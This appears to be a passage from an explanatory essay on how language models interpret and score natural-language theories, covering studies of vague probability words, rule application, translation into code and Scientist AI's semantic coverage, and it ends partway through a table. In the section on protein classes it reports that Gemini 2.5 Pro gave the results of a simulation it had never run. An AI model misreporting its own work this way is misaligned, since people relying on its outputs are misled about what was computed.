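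"Reduced" is fairer when the interpreter's errors are smaller than the gaps in the formulas that people would otherwise have used. For the 60% coin, the better of the two original formulas was ten percentage points out. If the interpreter gave some text a 58% chance of heads, the best forecast would be only two points out, and the divergence from the truth would fall from 0.020 to 0.0008 nats. Calling that error "moved" would hide the improvement. (With a poor enough interpreter, the error could also grow.)

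If the interpreter misreads the true theory, the true hypothesis is missing from the list when hypotheses are defined as probability distributions, but is on the list with the wrong likelihood when they are defined as sentences. Both descriptions refer to the same q and lead to the same posterior, so the choice between them makes no difference to someone who uses only the forecasts, or to the result of a safety check that uses only the forecasts.

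The difference matters when people read the texts or try to repair the system. Adding more texts can improve the forecasts without correcting the interpreter. With the $95 text added, the system labels every receipt correctly, but the threshold in its leading theory is $5 too low.

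## How well do current language models read and apply stated theories?

In the receipts example, an interpreter that mislabelled one receipt in ten made the true theory lose by 130,000 to one. A real interpreter could misunderstand a theory text, apply it differently to different cases, or turn it into probabilities that contradict each other. Models do well on most ordinary words and on exact calculations, provided they have time to reason or can run code. They are less reliable with vague words, and researchers have tested this less thoroughly. Many of the models in these studies are small or have since been replaced by stronger ones.

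### Understanding the words

Even old, small models can often distinguish clearly different meanings. "May" can express permission ("you may leave") or possibility ("it may rain"). In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-2 (2019) distinguished the two senses 96% of the time. RoBERTa (2019) was right 100% of the time with the surrounding text and 86% of the time without it. A version of RoBERTa trained on conversations with children did no better than chance, so this ability depends on the training text.

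Finer distinctions are harder. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares the dictionary senses that models and lexicographers choose for words in context. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.600 among the lexicographers and 0.551 between the best models and the lexicographers. After similar senses were merged, there was no statistically significant difference between the two. Both studies require a model to choose a meaning, so they don't show whether it would detect that a theory text has more than one.

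Words like "probably" and "might" matter more for a likelihood. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether one statement follows from another. For example, if Savir is probably going to be at a party, it follows that Savir might be there, but not that Savir is certain to be. Many models favoured "yes" or "no" whatever the question, so each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" and its accuracy on questions with the answer "no". Only nine models beat the 50% that random answers would get. The best, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, scored 67.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57%.

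These scores probably understate how well the models understand the words. Many of the questions were phrased negatively, and average accuracy fell to 29% on those that began "Does it not follow that". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of the time when asked whether it was "not correct" or "not valid". Someone who asks "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" often expects a "yes" if it is correct. Because of this ambiguity, which Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, some of the supposed errors may be normal readings of the question.

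On plain affirmative questions, Gemma 4 31B answered about 98% correctly, for both valid and invalid inferences. Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% of the valid inferences but also about a third of the invalid ones, including steps from "might" to "probably" and from "probably" to "certain". This is a real weakness, although the models were tested with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting wherever possible.

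Other wording changes had little effect. Average accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 71.4% across five ways of phrasing the affirmative question. Replacing "party" with "meeting" or a similar word changed a typical model's accuracy by about three percentage points.

### From words to numbers

A likelihood requires a number, so a model must assign a probability to a word like "probably", not just rank it above "might". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher values than people did for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which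 averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

A gap of this size could change which theory the data favor. Suppose a theory states that rain is "possible" on each January day in Montreal, and the record again has 9 rainy days out of 31. If "possible" means 37%, the data favor this theory over the rival theory, which gives a 20% chance, by about 1.3 to 1, but if it means 51%, they favor the rival by more than 10 to 1.

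The models' figure is not necessarily wrong, though, because people's answers for "possible" cluster near 0 and near 50%, and few people would choose the average of 37%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and interpret the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also give the same expression a higher value when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

A more serious problem arises if a model's judgment of whether a theory is true affects how it interprets the wording. An interpreter should work out what a theory predicts whether or not the theory is true. Petridis and colleagues cite experiments by Belem and colleagues in which models interpreted the same expression of uncertainty as a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they judged true than to one they judged false. The effect was much larger in models than in people.

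Suppose a model interprets "The coin lands heads four times in five" but gives a quarter of the weight to its own belief that the coin is fair. It would then assign heads a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 72.5%. More tosses of an 80% coin would not correct this forecast, just as they would not correct the earlier misreading of the sentence as 60%.

Models can also treat different words of degree as equivalent. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, or "drastically" more, and recorded the share of time it chose. Ten such words produced only five typical values. The model typically chose 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", but 45% for "moderately". When the instruction gave the current share as 75%, the model chose 80% for all ten words. If an interpreter treated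 theories this way, no data could distinguish a theory that predicts a slight effect from one that predicts a mild effect.

Some of this may be reasonable, since a share of 75% leaves little room for an increase, and "slightly more" has no clear meaning without a starting point. Tabach did not collect human answers for comparison. But vague words do seem particularly difficult for language models. *VAQUUM* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which language models' answers were closer to human judgments for exact quantifiers, such as "more than half", than for vague ones, such as "many".

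Converting a model's own words into numbers is difficult too. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used the values people gave to 115 expressions to score the confidence that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 expressed in their answers. The scores helped to separate right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school maths problems. Duan and colleagues propose fitting each word's value to how often the model is right when it uses that word. The designers of a system like AutoDiscovery, who chose the values of its five verdicts by hand, could do the same wherever they know the right answers.

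### Applying a stated rule

A model may understand a rule and still apply it badly. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose rules to explain a few examples, then compared how well software and GPT-4 itself applied those rules to new cases. On one task, which involved translating commands in a small invented language, software got every new case right in more than 80% of problems, while GPT-4 did so in almost none.

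The size of the drop depended on the task. In a related comparison, GPT-4 interpreted its own rules both when revising them and when applying them. It got every new case right in 52% of problems about lists of numbers, compared with 61% when software interpreted the rules. Such uneven drops in accuracy can make a true theory rank below a false one, as in the receipts example.

Later studies test related abilities. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave GPT-4o and several open models rules from invented languages, and found that every model showed some ability to follow every rule except the hardest. This shows that the models can apply unfamiliar rules, but not how often they make mistakes. New combinations of rules seem harder than familiar rules. When *RuleForge* (2026) gave a specially trained model the correct visual rule in words, the model's programs satisfied the rule 79% of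 the time for familiar rules and 50% for new combinations.

In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, on text games with hidden rules. In one game, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon will defeat it. People beat the best model by an average of 13% on efficient success, and by 30% on stating the rule. Replacing meaningful names with invented ones made little difference, so the models weren't relying much on familiar associations.

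The players in these games had to discover the rules, so a failure may come from a wrong guess about the rule rather than poor application of it. The larger gap in stating the rules still matters for theory texts, because it suggests that a model can act successfully without being able to state the right rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) similarly warns that high accuracy does not show that a model has found the rule people would find.

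### Turning theories into probabilities

When a theory is already a formula, newer models can calculate its likelihood well if they can reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of protein and told models exactly how measurements vary within each class. In one example, the measurement was −1.47. One class had a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, and another a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81. If both classes are normally distributed and have equal priors, the measurement favours the first by about 29 to 1. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B favoured that class by only 1.8 to 1. With reasoning, it calculated each likelihood and got the posterior right to three decimal places.

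The same pattern held across 40 runs. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the correct class over 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian.

A harder version has no exact formula, so solving it requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it reported the results of a simulation that it had not carried out. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it made rough approximations instead. With code, it wrote a correct simulation. For one example with four classes, the posteriors were:

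| Class | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The zeros in the fourth column are the most damaging errors, because later evidence can never raise a probability of zero.

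These results are strong evidence that models can calculate, but little evidence of how they interpret words, since the theories came with exact numbers. Filbry and colleagues also tested models on Twenty Questions, where the hypotheses are animals and the evidence is answers to questions such as "Does it swim?". They took the likelihoods from the model itself and checked whether its overall probabilities agreed with them. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. A model that always misunderstood "swim" in the same way could also pass this test.

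The probabilities a model gives in separate conversations often contradict each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance that conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88% chance that it would not. For almost every combination of model and type of contradiction, the probabilities were inconsistent in more than half the cases. When a model answered the related questions in a single conversation, the rate of inconsistency fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

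The rate for separate conversations somewhat overstates the problem. The researchers counted any discrepancy, however small, and the models' answers included some randomness. They also treated courts "blocking" restrictions on postal ballots as equivalent to "striking down" the restrictions, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen 2.5 sensibly gave blocking a 70% chance and striking down a 60% chance, but the researchers counted this as a contradiction.

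Still, separate conversations are probably the more relevant case for a system that scores thousands of theories. Even within one conversation, the order of questions can change the answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They asked for the probability that the man was the doctor, before and after revealing that one of the two had performed surgery. They also asked what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery, and calculated the posterior that each model's own figures implied.

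The reported posteriors were close to the implied ones. But in at least 99% of trials, the models gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery, which implies complete certainty about who is the doctor. Claude reported 100% certainty in all 210 sessions in which it gave these percentages first, but its median answer was 95% when it gave the posterior first. The order affected people's answers less.

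Vitali and Banaji consider the departures from Bayes' rule very small in practice. Over a long series of updates, however, the difference between 95% and 100% matters, because later evidence can overturn odds of 19 to 1 but not certainty.

Training can make updating more reliable. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns the user's preferences from the flights the user picks. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained to copy an ideal Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the ideal 84% of the time. A version trained on the user's actual choices agreed 69% of the time, and the original model's rate was close to the one third expected from guessing.

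The Bayesian training also made the model's errors less severe. When its recommendation was wrong, the model gave the ideal Bayesian's second choice an average probability of 52%, against 17% for the last choice. The order of the evidence made no significant difference. As with the proteins, though, the hypotheses were sets of numbers, so these results don't show that the training would help a model interpret a vague sentence.

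### Which errors would averaging remove?

If a model's errors are random, one can reduce them by asking the same question several times and averaging the answers. This helps even when the errors cancel out on average. Suppose a model reads "four times in five" as 70% on a random half of the tosses and 90% on the other half. Its average reading is correct, but over 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the variation typically lowers the text's likelihood by a factor of about 33. Averaging several answers for each toss before applying Bayes' rule would remove most of this penalty.

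The small models tested were poor at recovering a number from the word they had chosen for it. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe that number, and then asked separately what number the word stands for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points, GPT-5.4 nano by 26.8, and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. Both small models did worse than always answering 50, which would miss by an expected 25 points.

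Size seems to matter more than release date, since five full-size versions of GPT-5 all missed by 4.5 to 7.2 points. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also cites studies in which larger models broke rules of logic and probability less often.

Averaging would not remove the systematic errors. When Petridis and colleagues asked models to explain their answers, most became more consistent, but they still gave most probability words higher values than people do, and they disagreed more with each other. Sampling Haiku's responses to words of degree more randomly spread them out but did not restore the differences between the words. The effect of question order in the hospital example is also systematic, as is a tendency to let one's own beliefs influence how one interprets a word.

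Reasoning clearly reduces calculation errors, but it is less clear that it improves the interpretation of vague words. Asking for an explanation made several of the stronger models' answers for "possible" vary more, perhaps because they considered more than one meaning. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale when explaining "impossible", and once estimated a 90% chance. However, asking for a short explanation is a weaker test of the effect of reasoning than letting models reason fully. The benchmark by Hasan and colleagues doesn't provide that stronger test, because its models did little or no reasoning.

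### Testing the likelihood of a vague theory

None of these studies gives a model a vague theory and compares the model's q(x | t) with an intended distribution over the data. The protein experiments compare a model's probabilities with a known correct distribution, but only for exact theories. Petridis and colleagues use a human standard, but they test isolated words and ask for one number per word. Tabach tests vague words in a realistic instruction without a human standard.

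A vague sentence usually has no single intended distribution, so a fair test would have to use the range of ways people read it, not just the average. Suppose half of all readers take "possible" to mean a 5% chance of rain each day, and the other half take it to mean 50%. A model that answers 27.5% would match their average exactly. If days are independent, that model would give a probability of 0.153 to exactly 9 rainy days out of 31. Averaging the two groups' predictions for the whole month gives 0.0047, about 33 times lower.

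## Does translating theories into code remove the interpreter?

Language models calculate well when they can run code, but interpret vague words less reliably. This suggests having a model translate each theory text into a program once, then using the program to assign the probabilities. The model is no longer involved in scoring the theory, but the scores still depend on how it interpreted the text.

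### From a sentence to a program

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, applied this method to a guessing game. A player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judges which other numbers belong. Ellis's system works as follows:

1. After seeing the numbers, a language model proposes up to 100 concepts in English, such as "powers of two".
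2. Another model gives each description a prior probability.
3. A code-writing model translates each description into Python. It always picks the likeliest next piece of code, so each description gets only one program.
4. A computer runs the program on every number from 1 to 100 to find the set C of numbers that belong, then calculates the likelihood.

For each number x that the player saw,

P(x | t) = (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100 if x is in C, and ε/100 if it is not

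where |C| is the size of the set and ε is a small probability that someone picked the number at random. The formula rewards narrow concepts. If ε is negligible, the four numbers above favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 2,600 to 1, because there are 7 powers of two up to 100 and 50 even numbers. That count includes 1. A program that started from 2 would find only six, and the ratio would rise to about 4,800 to 1.

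*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand et al., 2023) proposes a more general version that translates observations and questions as well as theories. It translates them into a probabilistic programming language, in which programs can make random choices and infer their values from evidence. A theory such as "stronger players usually win" could become a program that gives each player a random strength and makes the stronger player likely to win each match. In this framework, a sentence in its context corresponds to a distribution over programs, whereas Ellis's system keeps only the most likely program.

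### A test with hidden rules

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a version of the game Zendo. The player sees a scene of coloured blocks that follows a hidden rule, such as "a blue and a red touch". The player then builds seven more scenes, learning after each one whether it follows the rule, and judges eight test scenes, four of which follow it.

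GPT-4 Turbo proposed rules in English, and GPT-3.5 translated them into code. After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo revised the rules that fitted the data worst, and the system then weighted all the rules by their likelihoods and a prior that favoured short ones. To choose the next scene, the system calculated which of several scenes suggested by the language model would best distinguish the current rules.

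The researchers compared hard rules, which allow no exceptions, with fuzzy ones. For a fuzzy rule,

P(positive result) = δ if the program returns "true", and f if it returns "false"

The system treats δ and f as uncertain, with priors centred on 0.7 and 0.1 respectively, and averages the likelihood over them. A hard rule has δ = 1 and f = 0, so one contrary result eliminates it.

The table shows the average number of test scenes judged correctly over ten hidden rules. Guessing would give 4.

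| Player | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules, proposed from all the results at once | 4.57 |
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 |
| People | 5.26 |
| Fuzzy rules, revised after each experiment | 5.35 |
| Hard rules, proposed from all the results at once | 6.01 |
| Hard rules, proposed at once and then refined | 6.18 |
| Hard rules, revised after each experiment | 6.55 |

Hard rules had an advantage because the hidden rules had no exceptions. But fuzzy rules, revised after each experiment, were much better at predicting where people would do well or badly. They explained 57% of the variation in people's accuracy, compared with 10% for hard rules.

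Fuzziness also reduces the effect of translation errors. If the code misjudges a single scene, a correct hard rule gets a likelihood of zero, while a correct fuzzy rule's likelihood falls by a factor of roughly three to seven. However, the system doesn't take the amount of fuzziness from the sentence. Every rule gets the same priors for δ and f, even though the paper's examples include "birds fly", which is almost always true, and "birds lay eggs", which is true about half the time. Adding "usually" to a rule wouldn't change those priors.

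Another rule in the study was "the majority of blocks is red", which the formal language psychologists had earlier designed for Zendo could not express. Both people and the system learned it 30% to 40% of the time. This is a good argument against small, purpose-built formal languages, but not against code in general, since Python can express the rule in one line.

### What becomes easier to check

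In the receipts example, a translator that left out the $5 delivery charge would write a program that made the same errors as the faulty interpreter, so the true theory would again lose. But a reader could find the mistake in one line of code, correct it, and rerun the program on every receipt, and the true theory would then win.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of systems that model their environment in text or code, says the advantages of code include exact reproducibility and that people can inspect and verify a program independently of the model that wrote it. Once the program exists, the likelihood no longer depends on the order of the questions or anything else in a prompt. A program can also calculate what a rule predicts for a scene that nobody has built. This helped in Zendo, where the system with hard rules scored 6.55 when it chose experiments by calculation, 5.84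 when it chose them at random, and 4.72 when the language model chose them.

Some programs estimate a likelihood by simulation, so their answers vary slightly between runs. More samples reduce this variation. Filbry and colleagues found that the remaining error in Gemini 2.5 Pro's protein program was consistent with sampling noise rather than a systematic bias.

But if nobody checks the code, translating a theory once can be worse than interpreting it separately for each case. Suppose a model omits the delivery charge at random 10% of the time. If it rereads the text for every receipt, it mislabels only about 1% of them, and after 100 receipts the true theory typically beats its rival by about 2.5 million to one. If it writes one program instead, that program has a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of always omitting the charge, in which case the true theory probably loses.

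### The translator still picks a reading

Readers can correct a missing delivery charge because the text specifies what the program should do. But "numbers around 20", which people in the guessing game treat as a matter of degree, gives no exact limits. Suppose the player sees 17, 19 and 23, and ε is 0.05. A program that accepts 15 to 25 assigns these numbers a likelihood about 14,000 times as high as one that accepts 18 to 22. Each program would give the same answer every time it ran, and neither contains a mistake that a reader could point to. Ellis acknowledges that translating into Python only deferred the problem of ambiguity.

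A complicated theory leaves more choices to the model that translates it into code. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 the same five psychological theories and collected 320 programs, each consisting of 11 equations. One model's program for a theory behaved more like the other model's program for that theory than like a program for a different theory in only 47% to 52% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. If the texts had largely determined the programs, this would have happened in most comparisons. Writing the theories as explicit instructions instead of connected prose did not reliably help.

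Models would probably disagree less than this about simpler theories, such as "a blue and a red touch". Here, every equation had to have exactly six terms, drawn from a list of 823, so the models had to decide much that the texts left open.

Translators also supply background assumptions. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave people and a system short descriptions of sports events and asked about the athletes. In one experiment, the descriptions mentioned qualities such as strength and effort but not how they affected the results. The system's language model, Llama-3.1-70B, added assumptions, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and then wrote a probabilistic program. The same model scored the intermediate drafts, but the only test of the final program was whether it ran.

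Even so, the system's answers matched people's answers about as closely as two groups of participants matched each other. This is encouraging, because people's understanding is the best standard we have for interpreting a vague text. However, the model had seen example programs for similar sports, so it did not have to work out the general form of the theory itself.

### Treating the program as the hypothesis

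One could also count the program as the hypothesis and treat the English sentence only as a way of finding it. Ellis points out that the guessing-game system fits this description, with the prior

P(program) = sum over texts t of P(t) · P(program | t)

On this view, the receipts program without the delivery charge is a false theory and deserves its low score. But a translator that always leaves out the charge may never write the correct program. In that case, the correct hypothesis is missing because of the misreading, and the forecasts stay the same.

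Python can express any computable theory, but a system can score only the programs it writes. Language models have made searching for those programs much more practical. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, modelled how people learn 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. Their system used only five proposals at a time, yet it predicted the rules' difficulty for people far better than an earlier system that searched up to 500,000 programs.

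Large programs are still hard to find. *PoE-World* (2025) reports that systems struggle beyond simple grid worlds when they search for one program to describe a whole environment. Its own system combines the predictions of many small programs and can model complex Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes several candidate programs, then revises them after they are scored against recorded data. Both approaches make the set of candidates more likely to include a good program, but neither guarantees it.

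### Where code needs an interpreter again

GPT-3.5 could turn "a blue and a red touch" into code because the researchers had already converted every Zendo scene into text that listed each block's colour, size and orientation, and which blocks it touched. In the version that people played, the blocks had continuous positions and angles, so someone had to decide what counts as touching before any program ran.

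There is no such list for "harm", "consent" or "intends". A program might define consent to an operation as an adult patient signing a form without pressure. It can look up the signature and the patient's age. To decide whether a relative's remark amounted to pressure, it needs a trained classifier or a further description, and either one is an interpreter. The definition might also be wrong, because a patient can sign freely without understanding the operation. Breaking the concept up is still useful, since people can check a judgment about one remark more easily than one about consent as a whole.

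Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues ran into this limit when they built a shopping assistant whose hypotheses are products and whose evidence is the customer's answers to questions. Python generally can't express whether a particular shampoo fits an answer, so the system uses a language model to estimate the likelihood.

*Language and Experience* (2025) divides the work differently. Its theories T are programs that describe the rules of a video game, and its evidence includes both experience of playing, E, and advice from other players, L:

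P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

The system estimates P(E | T) by running the program, but Llama-3.1-70B supplies P(L | T), the probability that someone would give this advice if the theory were true. The paper acknowledges that Llama is not an accurate model of human speakers, but says the method needs only relative likelihoods. Those are correct only if Llama is wrong by the same factor for every theory.

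### The case for formal world models

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue for using formal models as widely as possible in safety-critical systems. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical *world model* that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

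Some researchers argue that tests alone cannot guarantee that a system is safe, because testers may miss a failure and conditions may change after deployment. A formal world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this bound is only about 37%, but people can use it to judge how much to rely on the proof.

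For complex environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as probabilistic programs, which experts could audit. They also suggest favouring theories that survive translation into ordinary language and back. This check would catch some bad translations, but not a misreading repeated in both directions. For example, a translator could turn "the customer paid more than $100" into a program that ignores the delivery charge, then translate the program back into the original sentence.

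The safety specification is harder to formalise. The paper concedes that "harm" is a vague predicate with controversial borderline cases. One can replace it with something measurable, but a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so when a capable system optimises for that measure (Goodhart's law). Another option in the paper is to write the specification in logic and use neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. A proof would then show that the system avoids whatever the networks classify as harm, so its value would depend on how accurate that classification is.

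Dalrymple and colleagues reply that some useful specifications don't need such concepts. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens. This is a convincing case for formal methods, but only for dangers that someone can define in advance. They also argue that most other approaches to AI safety share the difficulty, because they too need a formal statement of what the system should do. That doesn't make "harm" any easier to define, and Scientist AI is meant to avoid the need for a formal definition by putting the question in ordinary language.

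A more promising suggestion is that AI systems could search for cases where two proposed definitions disagree. People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to write a general definition. If one definition of consent counted a signature given under pressure from a relative and another did not, a person could decide which was right without defining pressure.

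## Can doubt about meaning be carried as uncertainty?

A person can settle what a word means in one disputed case, but nobody can do this for every word in thousands of theories. The usual Bayesian reply is to treat the meaning as one more unknown. Instead of choosing a reading z of the theory text t, the system gives each reading a probability and averages:

p(x | t) = sum over z of p(z | t) · p(x | z)

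Here x is the whole record of observations, and p(z | t) is the probability that z is the right reading.

### Averaging over "often"

In the rain example, the likelihood of "It often rains in Montreal in January" was 0.155 if "often" means 30% of days and 0.0094 if it means 50%. Weighting the two meanings equally gives an average of about 0.082. The rival theory, that it rains on 20% of days, has a likelihood of 0.076, so the data hardly favour either theory. This seems right, because someone who doesn't know what "often" means should not be confident that the record supports or refutes the sentence.

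As with "possible", the average over readings has to cover the whole record. Averaging separately for each day would in effect treat "often" as meaning 40%. After ten Januaries in the same proportions, averaging over the whole record favours the text by about 600 to 1, while averaging day by day favours the rival by about 2.5 to 1. An interpreter that scores each day separately could therefore weight every reading correctly and still favour the wrong theory.

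### When the data choose the meaning

The same calculation also updates the probability of each reading. If the text is true, one January raises the probability of the 30% reading from 50% to 94%, because 0.155 / (0.155 + 0.0094) is 0.94. After ten Januaries, the 50% reading has a probability of about one in 1.5 trillion, so "often" is now taken to mean whichever frequency fits the record better.

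Rainfall alone can't show how people use an English word. The calculation seems to let rainfall data count as evidence about a word's meaning only because it assumes that the sentence is true, whatever it means. That assumption is reasonable if someone who knows the climate said the sentence. If an honest resident of Montreal says that it often rains there in January, and a gauge records rain on 30% of January days, we have learned something about how the resident uses "often".

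But suppose a language model wrote the sentence as a candidate theory, so nobody has vouched for it. The record should then change our beliefs about the weather and leave each reading of "often" at 50%. Say a 20% rate of rain has a prior of 0.5, and rates of 30% and 50% have priors of 0.25 each. After one January, the posteriors are about 0.48, 0.49 and 0.03. The probability that the sentence is true rises only from 25% to 26%, because a 30% rate makes it true only if "often" means 30%, not 50%.

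Fitting the meaning to the data can also protect a theory from refutation. Suppose the system allows nine equally weighted readings of "often", from 10% of days to 90% in steps of ten. If it rains on only 30 of the 310 days in ten Januaries, "It often rains" beats the 20% rival by more than 20,000 to 1, because one of its readings is 10%. Averaging over the nine readings penalizes this flexibility, but it divides the likelihood of the best reading by at most nine.

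Choosing the readings and their weights before looking at the data prevents the worst abuses. Requiring a word to keep its meaning from one sentence to the next also helps. Suppose the resident adds that it often snows in January, and snow falls on 16 of the 31 days. If both sentences are true, the rain record favours the 30% reading of "often" by about 17 to 1, and the snow record favours the 50% reading by about 23 to 1. The two records together are about five times less probable if "often" has a single meaning than if its meaning can differ between the sentences. With a single meaning, the evidence can count against the pair of sentences, which it could hardly do when the meaning could change.

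### Semantic coverage

Scientist AI is meant to represent doubt about meaning as uncertainty in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues define *semantic coverage* as the condition that the Predictor does not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data deductively warrant it. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer. In the earlier example, the right probability was 0.05 if "rains" means liquid rain and 0.4 if it includes snow. A Predictor that gives these readings weights of 90% and 10% should answer 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.085. When the data provide little evidence about what a label means, Bengio and colleagues recommend an uncertain answer or none.

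The definition of *semantic coverage* doesn't specify how much weight the intended reading needs. A reading with a weight of one in a million has almost no effect on the answer, even though the Predictor hasn't strictly excluded it. The paper does give a threshold for a related condition, *epistemic caution*. At a level of 0.1, for example, a Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the Bayesian posterior is below 90%. A user who sees only 0.085 also can't tell whether it reflects uncertainty about the word or about the weather.

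Matching the Bayesian posterior also doesn't guarantee semantic coverage. After ten Januaries, the posterior gave almost no probability to the 50% reading of "often", although the record didn't deductively rule it out. If whoever wrote the sentence meant 50%, a Predictor that matched this posterior perfectly would confidently exclude the intended reading. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat coverage as a separate part of accuracy, and they assume it. Their Assumption 4.11 states that with enough contextualized data and computation, the trained Predictor will have semantic coverage for the kinds of statement that matter.

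In their mathematics, each statement refers to a single true-or-false variable, so no variable represents how the statement is read. The system could instead express doubt about what "rain" means as uncertainty between causal models. In one model, the rain variable equals 1 only if liquid water falls, and in another it also equals 1 for snow. Each reading would then have a prior and gain or lose probability like any other hypothesis.

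### Semantic anchoring

The main argument for Assumption 4.11 is semantic anchoring, the expectation that a label will settle on its ordinary meaning because it has to explain many records. For "It rained in Montreal on 3 January", Bengio and colleagues would include records from many authors, periods and languages: paraphrases, translations, measurements, and statements that follow from it or contradict it.

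Suppose the Predictor counts snow as rain. That reading explains a cancelled picnic well, but not a diary entry that reports snow without rain, or a French forecast of "neige sans pluie". The Predictor could treat each such record as a mistake, but it would have to do so thousands of times. If each record is independently 20 times as probable under the ordinary reading, five are enough to overcome prior odds of a million to one in favour of the wrong reading.

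Bengio and colleagues also expect a hidden meaning that diverges from the usual one to incur a description-length penalty. The penalty would matter most for meanings that no record contradicts. For example, "rain" might mean rain until 2030 and snow afterwards, which is consistent with everything written so far. If the exception adds 20 bits to the causal model, it reduces that reading's prior by a factor of about a million.

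The penalty helps less against simple misreadings. "Any precipitation" is not obviously longer than "liquid precipitation", so the evidence has to distinguish between them. As in the receipts example, the length prior also does not penalise a strange rule in the interpreter itself, which here is the Predictor's neural network. Training has to remove such a rule by penalising answers that depart from the posterior.

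The paper also gives a more specific reason to expect the Predictor to match a language model's grasp of language. In principle, one could recover a language model's next-word probabilities from the Predictor by asking it how probable statements such as "the next word of this text is 'rain'" are. To answer well, the Predictor would need to have learned a great deal about how words are used, though its variables could still refer to something else.

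Anchoring should therefore work best for words like "rain", which appear in many kinds of record and refer to something instruments can measure. There is much less to anchor "harm" or "consent" to, because most of the records are opinions and the speakers disagree about the meaning as well as the facts.

### Testing the assumption

Bengio and colleagues describe these assumptions as premises supported by informal arguments. They propose testing Assumption 4.11 with *minimal pairs*, statements that differ in one respect. The examples below illustrate the kinds of test they list.

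| Test | Example | A misreading that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and translation | "It rained" and "Il a plu" should get the same probability | counting snow as rain in both languages |
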